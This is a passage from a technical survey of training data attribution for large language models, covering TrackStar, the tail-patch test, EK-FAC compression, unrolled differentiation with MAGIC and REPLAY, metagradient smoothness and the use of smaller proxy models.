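*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest published run of this kind. The team pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of English web text with 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. They scored every passage, without first narrowing the candidates by text search. Their method, TrackStar, processes each gradient in four steps.

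1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. The optimizer, the part of the training program that makes the updates, already keeps an estimate of this. Without the correction, a few parameters with very large gradients could dominate every comparison. The division has to come before the projection, which mixes the parameters together.
2. Project the result to 65,536 numbers, using a pair of small matrices as LoGra does.
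3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R is a covariance matrix like TRAK's.
4. Divide by the length of the result.

The score is the inner product of the processed gradients of the query and the passage. Both gradients have length 1, so the score is the cosine of the angle between them.

R combines the covariance of the training passages' gradients with that of the queries' gradients. The queries were 5,415 facts phrased as prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:", and many shared a template. When R used only the training covariance, passages that resembled the template kept appearing near the top. Chang and colleagues therefore weighted the query covariance 0.99 and the training covariance 0.01, which suppresses whatever the queries have in common.

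The stored gradients filled 87 terabytes, at four bytes per number. Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model to check the scores was infeasible, so a new test that needs less compute, the tail-patch test, replaced it. The test trains the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measures the change in the probability of the right answer. The tail-patch score is the average change over the top ten passages for every query. In the table, all three methods include the optimizer correction.

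| Score | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Cosine | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Dividing by gradient length accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages, which tend to have large gradients. Chang and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that this division improved the tail-patch score, since a passage with a large gradient might be expected to change the answer more. They attributed the improvement to reduced noise. Random projection would produce such noise, because its errors are proportional to gradient length, and in a search over 365 million passages, those with the largest errors end up near the top of the results.

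TRAK performed poorly at this scale. Its mean reciprocal rank for finding a sentence that states a fact fell from 0.401 among about 300 candidates to 0.001 among 19.6 million. (This is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct sentence, so 1 means a correct sentence always comes first.) Chang and colleagues mainly blame TRAK's lack of a length correction and its use of log-odds with the factor for the model's confidence applied once per example instead of once per token. Yu and colleagues later succeeded with log-odds using a separate gradient for each token, so the two findings are compatible.

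For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, nearly 40% of the top passages stated the fact, and another 40% at least partly matched one of the names in it. Given a prompt about where a man called Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. The model may well have predicted the city from the name. But for a prompt about the city where Cadillac was formed, the top passage advertised a podcast about comics and had no apparent connection with cars or Detroit.

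Chang and colleagues also published TrackStar's results for open-ended text, but their measurements all concern short factual answers.

### Why the tail-patch test is weaker than retraining

The tail-patch test measures how one more training step on a passage would change the finished model, whereas retraining without the passage measures the effect of having trained on it originally. If the model learned a fact completely from a passage, the passage's gradient may now be close to zero, and another step on it will change almost nothing. A passage that the model learned less well can produce a larger change even if it contributed nothing to the answer.

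The test also resembles the methods it is supposed to check. For a small step of plain gradient descent, the change in the answer's log-probability is approximately

learning rate × (gradient of the answer's log-probability) · (minus the gradient of the passage's loss)

The tail-patch score is an influence score without the curvature correction, computed on the same finished model. A high score therefore confirms that the compressed comparison found passages whose gradients favour the answer. It cannot reveal errors caused by using the finished model's gradients. Because passages are tested one at a time, it also doesn't show what would happen if a whole group of near-copies were missing from the training data.

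Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, did compare TrackStar with retraining, on a much smaller scale. They continued the pretraining of three models on 512 short sequences, then repeated the run 50 times, leaving out a different sequence each time, and measured how the loss changed on 64 test passages. TrackStar's scores had a rank correlation with these changes of 0.52 for GPT-2, 0.33 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.37 for OLMo-3-7B. The scores therefore partly predict the effect of removing a sequence and retraining, at least for a run of 16 updates that had only just ended. In a real corpus, documents may have had their effect hundreds of thousands of updates earlier.

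### What compression and normalisation lose

Compressing gradients seems to worsen results more for larger models. In Chang and colleagues' tests, results for the two smaller models levelled off at around 65,536 numbers per gradient, but results for the 8-billion-parameter model were still improving as they kept more numbers, until they ran out of memory. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran EK-FAC with and without compressing each layer to 64 × 64 numbers. The table gives the correlation with retraining and the time for all 64 queries on one B200, a newer data-centre processor.

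| Model | Full EK-FAC | Compressed EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.66 in 17 s | 0.70 in 15 s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.43 in 447 s | 0.42 in 50 s |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.40 in 3,444 s | 0.30 in 126 s |

On the largest model, compression cut the time required by 96% and reduced the correlation by a quarter. The comparison covers only three models from different families, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

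Dividing by the gradient's length biases scores towards short texts. Suppose a web page has 25 paragraphs whose gradients are equally long and perpendicular to each other, and only one paragraph is relevant to the query. The page's gradient is the sum of all 25, so its inner product with the query is the same as the relevant paragraph's. But the sum is five times as long, so the page gets a fifth of the paragraph's score, even though a small training step on either would change the answer by the same amount.

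The bias disappears if the page only repeats the relevant paragraph. With 25 copies, the inner product and the length both grow 25-fold, so the cosine does not change. This may partly explain why TrackStar still retrieved some long, repetitive pages. For the prompt "Présent is in the following language:", to which the model wrongly answered "English", one of the top results repeated a notice that an entry "is only available in English".

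Normalisation also removes information about gradient length, so two documents whose gradients point in the same direction get the same score, even if one gradient is a hundred times longer and moves the model a hundred times as far. Adding up such scores therefore does not predict the effect of removing a group of documents. TrackStar's mixed covariance also makes a document's score for one query depend on which other queries the researcher included.

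### Learned embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a short list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. One could train such a model to predict influence scores, using query-document pairs that a slower method has already scored, or groups of documents whose effect has been measured by retraining. Training would adjust the model until the inner product of the query's list and the document's list approximates the known score. Adding a document to the index would then take one pass through a small network, with no gradient from the large model.

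Similarity of meaning alone is a weaker guide to influence. When Chang and colleagues retrieved passages with Gecko, a general-purpose embedding model, the tail-patch score was +0.54%, compared with +2.11% for TrackStar. Training an embedding model on influence scores should narrow that gap, but the embedding model would also reproduce any systematic errors in the scores, and it could fail on kinds of query missing from its training pairs. It would also go out of date if the developer trained the large model further, because its embeddings depend only on the text.

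### Running times and the largest models

Two open-source libraries now cover most of these methods. One of them, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), provides the first public version of TrackStar. A user can store compressed gradients for later queries, or stream the corpus once and keep only the scores for queries fixed in advance. Streaming needs little storage and no compression, but every new set of queries requires another pass through the corpus. Bergson can also collect gradients during an ordinary training run, which slows the run by an estimated 17%. On a machine with eight A100s, it handled models of up to 72 billion parameters with plain gradient products and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

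The dattri-LLM library ran both methods on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 GPUs. Some of its optimizations are exact. For example, a gradient for 512 tokens in a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has 67 million entries, but the activations and output derivatives that determine it have only 10.5 million. For each layer and operation, the library estimates whether using the full gradient or these smaller components needs less arithmetic, and chooses accordingly.

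Liu and colleagues measured how many 512-token sequences per second each library could process on four H200s:

| Model size | dattri-LLM, gradient products | Bergson, gradient products | dattri-LLM, EK-FAC | Bergson, EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 68.8 | 337 | 2.9 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 | 38.6 | out of memory |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | out of memory |

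The EK-FAC columns are not directly comparable, because dattri-LLM compressed the gradients before estimating the curvature and Bergson did not. Liu and colleagues timed TrackStar in Bergson on their retraining test. Scoring the 512 sequences for all 64 queries on one B200 GPU took 34 seconds for GPT-2 and 368 seconds for OLMo-3-7B.

These benchmarks used only 512 sequences. For a model with 7 billion parameters, dattri-LLM's EK-FAC processed 83.9 sequences, or about 43,000 tokens, per second. At that rate, four H200s would need 43 days to score C4 and 11 years to score a corpus of 15 trillion tokens. The work divides easily among machines, so a developer with thousands of processors could score the larger corpus in days, but few outside researchers could.

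A sample of the corpus is enough for questions about kinds of data. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) scored about 1,000 to 2,600 examples for each interval between saved checkpoints to find which subjects moved a model towards its final parameters at each stage. But finding the one document that taught a model a dangerous fact requires searching the whole corpus, because a small sample would almost certainly miss it.

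## Can the training run itself be differentiated?

Influence functions and their compressed versions take their gradients from the finished model and don't account for when each example appeared in training. But a training run is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, so a program can differentiate it from end to end, a method called unrolling. The derivative describes how each later update, and therefore the final model, would have changed if one example had counted slightly less.

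### Carrying a missing example through later steps

Suppose a run has steps numbered 0 to T − 1 and uses an example once, at step k. With plain gradient descent, the example contributes −η_k × g to that update, where η_k is the learning rate (divided by the batch size if the loss is an average) and g is the example's gradient at that step. Removing the example shifts the parameters by +η_k × g at that step.

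The next step then starts from shifted parameters, so its gradient changes too, by about H times the shift, where H is the Hessian of that step's loss. A shift r becomes

new r = r − ηHr = (I − ηH)r

and every later step multiplies it by another factor of this kind. With q as the gradient of the measurement at the end of the run,

predicted change on removal = η_k × q · (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − η_{k+1}H_{k+1}) g

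An example that appears several times gets one such term for each appearance. The derivation does not require the run to have reached a minimum.

The training data is again the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, now used one at a time. The parameter starts at 0, and with a learning rate of 0.5, each step moves it halfway to the next number. In the order 10, 1, 2, 3, it goes to 5, 3, 2.5 and 2.75. Without the 10, it goes to 0.5, 1.25 and 2.125, so removing the 10 changes the result by −0.625. The formula gives the same change. The gradient for the 10 is 0 − 10 = −10, and because the curvature is 1, each of the three later steps halves the shift, which gives 0.5 × (−10) × 0.5³ = −0.625.

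Moving the 10 to a later place in the order makes its effect larger:

| Place of the 10 | Shift at its own step | Change at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| First | −5.00 | −0.63 |
| Second | −4.75 | −1.19 |
| Third | −4.38 | −2.19 |
| Last | −3.94 | −3.94 |

Along a direction with negative curvature, the factors enlarge a shift instead of shrinking it. For example, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of −0.5, the factor is 1.005, so the shift grows by 0.5% per step. This growth is harmless over a few hundred steps but becomes a problem over tens of thousands.

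### What the cheaper versions drop

The full calculation needs the parameters from every training step after the one that used the example. Storing them takes so much space that earlier work on large models unrolled only the last pass through the data, according to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024). Several methods avoid the need for so much storage by simplifying the formula.

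TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, adds up how much the query's loss changed each time training used the example. If every step used a single example, these changes would add up to the whole change in the query's loss. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls that assumption unrealistic, because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. In practice, one computes

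TracIn score = sum over saved checkpoints of η × (query gradient · example gradient)

as if training had used each example once between checkpoints. This leaves out every factor of (I − ηH). In the table above, TracIn would report the middle column, which is right for a 10 at the end of the run and eight times too large for a 10 at the start. Examples with unusually large gradients also tend to get exaggerated scores, as *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes.

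*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) introduced In-Run Data Shapley, which treats each update as a small game among the examples in the batch. It uses the Shapley value to divide the resulting change in the query's loss among them, then adds up each example's shares over the run. If the change is a sum of one term per example, each example's share is its own term, which is the same gradient product that TracIn uses. The shares add up to the total fall in the loss. But each game starts from the parameters that the real run had reached, so this method also doesn't account for how a missing example would have altered later steps. It also needs the query before training starts, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, so it can't be used to explain a surprising answer discovered after the model is finished.

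SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, keeps an approximate version of the later factors. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that, within each segment, gradients and curvatures vary around fixed averages and are independent of each other. The experiments used six checkpoints instead of one per step.

The effect of this assumption is easiest to see along a single direction. Suppose the curvature stays at c for K steps, and the example pushes equally hard at each step. Every push shrinks by a factor of (1 − ηc) at each later step, so the pushes add up to a geometric series:

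total = (1 − (1 − ηc)^K) ÷ c

For a long segment and a steep direction, the series gives 1/c, the same as the influence function. With η = 0.01, K = 1,000 and c = 10, both give 0.1. For a nearly flat direction with c = 0.001, the influence function gives 1,000, while the series gives about 10, because 1,000 small steps can't move the parameters any further. The length of training therefore limits the result in flat directions, as the damping term does in an influence function, but without requiring a choice of λ.

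SOURCE can also separate stages of training, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. Influence functions assume that the final parameters are optimal for the data from both stages, which is false if the model has partly forgotten the pretraining data. Bae and colleagues report that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods on tasks from regression to language modelling, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages. Averaging over segments still loses a lot of accuracy, and in a later comparison by Quirke and colleagues, SOURCE's results were much closer to those of EK-FAC than to those of exact differentiation.

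### The wrong optimizer

The product of (I − ηH) factors describes plain gradient descent, but developers train most current models with AdamW. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its squared gradient, then divides the first by the square root of the second. If one parameter's gradients are usually around 100 and another's around 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first 10,000 times as far, while AdamW moves both by about the same amount. Removing an example also changes the running averages, which carry the effect of the removal into later updates.

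Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this mismatch matters. They skipped one example at one step, finished the run with everything else unchanged, and compared the result with the prediction. They sorted the errors into three kinds:

- configuration errors, where the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used
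- algorithm errors, mainly from replacing a curved response with a straight line
- system errors, such as rounding, which were relatively small

The main configuration error involved the optimizer. The correction, AdamW-influence, tracks the shift in the parameters and in both of AdamW's running averages, which takes about three times the memory and computation. The table gives rank correlations with the true effects.

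| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network on handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B on instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction doesn't combine well with random projection because AdamW rescales each parameter separately, while a projection mixes the parameters together. Deng and colleagues instead kept a random subset of the gradient's entries and, for the language models, averaged the results over ten subsets. In-Run Data Shapley also needs adapting for Adam, because the original version applies only to plain gradient descent. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) addresses this limitation.

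Once the calculation uses the right optimizer, most of the remaining error comes from the straight-line approximation. Each training step adds some error, more at a high learning rate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Near the end of a run, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate tested. When the researchers used the scores to choose training data during a run, the best number of steps to look ahead also depended on the learning rate, rising from 5 at 10⁻² to 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴.

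They also derived a way to estimate each example's error without retraining. The estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true errors on small image classifiers, so users could at least identify which scores not to trust.

The approximation works best at low learning rates, where training barely changes the model, so the high correlations there are less encouraging than they look. The Llama run had 512 examples in batches of 8, or 64 steps, and AdamW usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, hardly any parameter could have moved by more than about 0.00003 over the whole run.

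### Running the derivative backwards

Working backwards from the query scores all the examples at once, instead of requiring a separate calculation to trace each example's removal forwards. In the run with the order 10, 1, 2, 3, the measurement is the final parameter, so its sensitivity to the state after the last step is 1. Each step further back halves the sensitivity, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Multiplying the shift that removing an example causes at its own step by the sensitivity just after that step gives the exact effect of the removal: −0.625 for the 10, +0.5 for the 1, +0.25 for the 2 and −0.25 for the 3.

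Together, these derivatives form the metagradient, the gradient of the measurement with respect to the data weights. Standard automatic differentiation software can compute it in principle, but it stores the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that this would take terabytes even for a toy run on handwritten digits. Differentiating one training step at a time requires storing only the optimizer's state before each step, but even those states take too much space for a large model. With a billion parameters and AdamW's two running averages for each, one state takes 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so the states for 1,024 steps take about 12 terabytes.

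Their algorithm, REPLAY, recreates states instead of storing them all. It fixes every random choice, so restarting from a saved state reproduces the original run exactly. For 1,024 steps, a program could save one state every 32 steps. To go backwards, it restarts from the last saved state, recreates and stores the 32 states of that segment, differentiates through them in reverse, deletes them and moves to the segment before. It never holds more than about 64 states, which take up less than 800 gigabytes. For longer runs, it can divide the segments again. With k segments at each level and T training steps, storage grows in proportion to k × log_k(T), and the algorithm goes through training 1 + log_k(T) times. For 1,024 steps, that means about three passes with k = 32, or 11 passes with k = 2, where it needs to store only around 20 states.

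MAGIC, the attribution method of Ilyas and Engstrom, applies REPLAY to the data weights:

1. Train the model with every random choice fixed, saving the states that REPLAY needs.
2. Compute the gradient of the measurement with respect to the final state. This is the starting sensitivity.
3. Go back one step, load its state and its batch, and differentiate the update with respect to the data weights. Multiplied by the sensitivity, this gives the contribution of each example in the batch.
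4. Differentiate the same update with respect to the state before it, which gives the sensitivity one step earlier.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the start, then add up each example's contributions.

MAGIC differentiates the updates the optimizer actually made, so it has no optimizer mismatch, and it uses no approximate Hessian or projection. This gives the exact derivative for one particular training run (single-model attribution). The only remaining approximation is using that derivative to predict the effect of fully removing training data.

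### How well MAGIC predicts retraining

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the data and retraining with the same random choices. They trained ResNet-9, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA on three sets of instructions and measured its losses on multiple-choice exam questions.

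With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for ResNet-9, compared with 0.25 for existing methods, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, where existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. MAGIC is therefore the first surrogate here that might be used to estimate how much a group of examples mattered, as well as which group mattered more. The test favours MAGIC in one respect, because the retrained models shared the original's random choices, whereas TRAK averages over models and so estimates an effect less specific to one training run.

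The predictions get worse as more data is removed, because the response to the data weights is curved. In the example with four numbers, removing both the 10 and the 1 leaves the run 2, 3, which ends at 2, a change of −0.75. Adding their separate effects predicts −0.625 + 0.5 = −0.125. In the tests, MAGIC's LDS fell somewhat as the share of removed data rose to 20%. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with another ResNet-9, where the LDS was 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed.

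MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which in practice takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model. For one query on CIFAR-10, that is about 15 minutes on an A100, and TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer. For 1,000 queries, MAGIC would need as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the other two would need hardly more than for one query. MAGIC therefore suits an engineer investigating one bad output from a fine-tuned model. For pretraining, even a single query would take several times as much compute as the developer's largest training run.

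An open-ended behaviour can be measured as an average over many responses or judged scores, and because that average is a single number, one backward pass is enough. Quirke and colleagues did this with a biosecurity test. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA on 130 million tokens and scored every training token for its effect on the model's loss on the test questions. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens. The library offers a variant of REPLAY that recomputes less but stores more, with storage growing as the square root of the number of steps.

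### Training that is smooth enough

The exact derivative is useful only if the response to the data weights is reasonably smooth. For standard training it often isn't. Engstrom and colleagues found that the metagradients of ordinary training routines were often infinite. They proposed a check that takes three training runs. Let f₀, f₁ and f₂ be the measurements with the data weights unchanged, moved a small distance h in some direction, and moved 2h in the same direction. Then

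roughness = |f₂ − 2f₁ + f₀| ÷ h²

The value is 0 for a straight line. When it is large, the derivative changes quickly, so the derivative at the original weights is a poor predictor of what happens when an example's weight drops to zero.

One cause is the square root in AdamW. If v is the running average of a parameter's squared gradients, the derivative of √v is 1/(2√v), which is 500,000 for v = 10⁻¹² and infinite for v = 0. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the root limits the derivative to 500. Other changes to the training routine can also help, though finding a suitable version takes work. Ilyas and Engstrom also found a simpler workaround, which is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the effect of data the model saw in those first steps.

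These remedies have to be in place before training. If a developer has already trained a model with a recipe that isn't smooth, retraining with a smooth version produces a different model, and the metagradients describe that new model rather than the original. Open-weight models are often released without their intermediate training states, in which case outsiders can unroll only the fine-tuning they do themselves.

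### Sharing one backward pass among many queries

Because differentiation is linear, a backward pass can start from any weighted combination of the query gradients, and it returns the same combination of their influence scores. Chen and colleagues use this to estimate the scores of many queries with fewer passes than queries.

Suppose two queries have unknown influence scores of (4, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 0) for three training examples. One backward pass from the sum of the query gradients returns the summed scores, (6, 3, 0). An extra forward pass through the training run then gives the inner product of each query's scores with this sum, which is 30 for the first query and 15 for the second. Dividing these by 45, the squared length of (6, 3, 0), gives 2/3 and 1/3. Multiplying (6, 3, 0) by each fraction recovers both sets of scores exactly.

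This works because the two sets are proportional. If the sets were (4, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the combined pass would return (4, 1, 0), and the estimates would be about (3.8, 0.9, 0) and (0.24, 0.06, 0). The first estimate is nearly right, but the second gives most of the credit to the wrong example because the query with larger scores dominated the combination.

Chen and colleagues therefore offer two ways of choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to minimize the total squared error in the scores, so queries with large scores count most. It uses the directions along which the query gradients vary most. SPELL is designed to achieve a high LDS, which counts every query equally regardless of score size. SPELL starts with a few rounds of MAGE, then gives less weight to queries with large estimated scores so that the others get a share of the measurements.

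They tested both on a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. Each query was the loss on one token after an unseen passage. The table covers 500 queries with 1% of the data removed. The error is relative to the size of the true scores, so 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting zero every time.

| How the passes are chosen | Error with 50 passes | LDS with 50 passes | LDS with 100 passes |
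|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random combinations | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| One query per pass | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.995 with all 500 backward passes. Among the methods that need less compute, SPELL predicts removals best, but with a fifth of the passes it reaches only a little over half of MAGIC's accuracy. Even the best possible set of 100 combinations, which one could find only by already knowing all the scores, reached 0.61. The influence scores of different stories evidently have too little in common for a small number of measurements to capture them.

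### Models trained from scratch

Most of MAGIC's successes with language models involve fine-tuning, where the model starts from a good solution and doesn't move far. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested it on models that learned a skill from scratch. They trained GPT-2-style models with 86 million and 152 million parameters on a mixture of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as "88 * 2 = 176", verbal procedures and code traces. It included chains such as multiplying and then adding, but never adding and then multiplying, which the 200 test problems required. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

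On the full run of the 86-million-parameter model, MAGIC broke down. The running sensitivity grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards, and the run had 30,518 steps. Single-precision numbers go up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, whereas

1.004^30,518 ≈ 10⁵³ and 1.005^30,518 ≈ 10⁶⁶

Starting from a size of 1, the sensitivity would pass the limit after about 22,200 steps at the lower rate and 17,800 at the higher one, so the earliest 27% to 42% of the run would have no finite scores. In the experiment, 44.7% of the training blocks (512 tokens each) had no finite scores.

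Clipping the sensitivity whenever it grew too large removed the overflow but did not make the scores useful. The LDS was 0.22 on one seed and 0.17 on another, with only 12 retrained models each, and neither was distinguishable from chance. A number format with a wider range probably wouldn't have helped either, because the factors that enlarge the sensitivity going backward through training also enlarge small disturbances going forward. At 0.4% per step, a disturbance of one part in ten million grows ten-million-fold in about 4,000 steps. The derivative of such a run therefore describes only the effects of changes far smaller than removing a block.

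Increasing the constant under AdamW's square root didn't solve the problem, because the model failed to learn arithmetic at values of 10⁻⁴ or more. No setting that Lee and colleagues tried gave both a capable model and stable scores for the full run.

Short windows worked much better. Starting from each of four saved checkpoints of the larger model, the researchers trained for 100 more steps on new blocks and attributed only those steps. They checked the scores against 48 retrained models per window, each trained without 1% of the window's blocks.

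| Test problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 17 of 200 | 0.86 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.99 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.99 |

A plain gradient product at the starting checkpoint scored only 0.21 and 0.13 on the two windows of this model where it was tested. The LDS fell quickly as windows got longer. On the smaller model, with 256 blocks per step, it was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 and −0.08 for 400. Small batches also did badly, but those windows had more steps as well, so the experiment can't separate the effect of batch size from that of window length.

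A window's scores explain only a small part of how the model acquired the skill. The number of solved problems changed by only a few within a window, so the scores explain small decreases in the loss but not the moment the skill appeared. They also omit everything the model learned before the window.

Each ranking of individual blocks applied only to the run it came from. When the researchers kept the same blocks but changed the batch size, optimizer or damping, the rank correlation between two sets of scores was −0.01 to 0.09. Between seeds, it was 0.00 to 0.08. Averaging over seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom suggest for predicting a new model, would therefore be slow. If scores from two seeds correlate at 0.05, the Spearman–Brown formula for averages implies that two independent averages would need 76 seeds each to correlate at 0.8. Each seed takes as much computation as 3 to 5 training runs,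 so one average would take as much as 228 to 380 runs per query.

Patterns by type of data did carry over between runs. As the skill emerged, worked examples and isolated facts were about two to three times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the data as a whole, but they were just as common among the most harmful 5%. Because their blocks moved the loss strongly in both directions, these counts don't show that either type helped overall. Lee and colleagues tested the effect of each type by deleting it and training for eight passes over the remaining data. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 148 after a random deletion of the same size. Without isolated facts it solved 126, without code traces 139 and without verbal procedures 144.

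The four types ranked in the same order by these losses as they did among the most helpful blocks. Four items would match by chance one time in 24, so this is weak evidence that window scores predict the effect of deleting a whole type. Worked examples also had the same layout as the test problems, so part of the loss from deleting them may have come from removing that layout.

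## Can a smaller model, or brief training on the output, stand in for retraining?

Unrolling a training run takes several times the computation of the run itself, so few people can do it for a large model. Researchers can instead study a proxy model, which is smaller or needs less computation for some other reason. If a change in the data affects both models in the same way, they can retrain the proxy, or compute influence scores on it, and apply the results to the large model.

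### Whole data sources and single examples

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested how well small language models can stand in for larger ones. They trained models of several sizes on each of ten training distributions. Some distributions came from sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific articles, and others were web text selected by algorithms. For each of six test sets, they correlated the small models' losses with those of the largest models, which had 760 million parameters.

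The losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated highly with those of the largest models, although each smaller model took 175 times less computation to train. It had about 13 times fewer parameters and was also trained on about 13 times fewer tokens. The smallest models, which had about 40 million parameters and took 370 times less computation, still agreed well with the largest on four test sets, but less well on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

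A proxy can be useful even when it can't do the task. On HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right ending for a passage, some proxies did no better than guessing, yet their losses still rose and fell with those of the large models. Better data can raise the probability of the right ending without making it the model's first choice, so the loss improves before the accuracy does.

The proxy's training settings also matter. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2026) points out that developers tune settings such as the learning rate for the data they have chosen, while comparisons between proxies usually keep the settings fixed. The dataset that performs best at fixed settings may therefore not be the best once the settings are tuned for each dataset. The paper recommends training proxies at a reduced learning rate. In tests on 23 ways of preparing data, comparisons made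 this way correlated strongly with those from fully tuned large models.

These are all comparisons between whole datasets. Switching from Wikipedia to books changes every training step, whereas removing one document changes very little, so small and large models can agree about the effect of the first and disagree about the second. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small and large models often agreed on single *test* examples (on most of HellaSwag, less often on SQuAD), but the study still varied the training data only across the ten whole distributions.

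Khaddaj and colleagues computed TRAK scores, which estimate the influence of single training examples, on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of the largest one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score (LDS) fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even with proxies 1,000 times smaller than the target. The small drop is encouraging for proxies, but 0.21 is already a low score. They acknowledge that proxies might compare less well if the attribution method were better.

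For language models, they used TRAK scores from proxies to choose pretraining data for the 760-million-parameter model. The chosen data beat random data at every proxy size, but the advantage began to shrink once training the proxy took about a quarter of the computation needed to train the target. This fourfold gap is much narrower than the 175-fold one for whole distributions. The top-scoring examples for SQuAD included an Australian nature quiz for one model and residents' questions about a city council for another, so the models may agree more on the type of text than on specific documents. Lee and colleagues similarly found that patterns by type of data carried over between training runs but rankings of single blocks did not.

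Using a smaller model as a proxy also saves less computation on influence scores than on retraining. Khaddaj and colleagues estimate that training a model with 8 billion parameters takes nearly 3,900 times as much computation as training one with 125 million. They estimate that training the larger model and scoring 80 million examples with it takes only 82 times as much as doing both with the smaller one, because most of that work is computing gradients for the same 80 million examples.

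### Attribution for a closed model

An outsider may need a proxy because the developer publishes neither the model's parameters nor the details of its training. Zhang, Deng and colleagues simulated this with three small target models in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025). They trained various proxies on the target's data, computed TRAK scores on each proxy, and checked the scores against 50 copies of the target retrained on random subsets of that data.

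| Target | Proxy | Size relative to target | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, on photographs of cats and dogs | Same architecture | 1 | 0.32 |
| | ResNet-9 with more layers | 2.3 | 0.28 |
| | Tiny ResNet | 0.015 | 0.21 |
| | ResNet-18 | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| | Multilayer perceptron | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, on piano music | Same architecture, 6 layers | 1 | 0.46 |
| | 3 layers | 0.5 | 0.45 |
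| | 9 layers | 1.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2, on Wikipedia text | Same architecture | 1 | 0.17 |
| | DistilGPT2 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| | GPT-2 with 3.7 million parameters | 0.03 | 0.10 |

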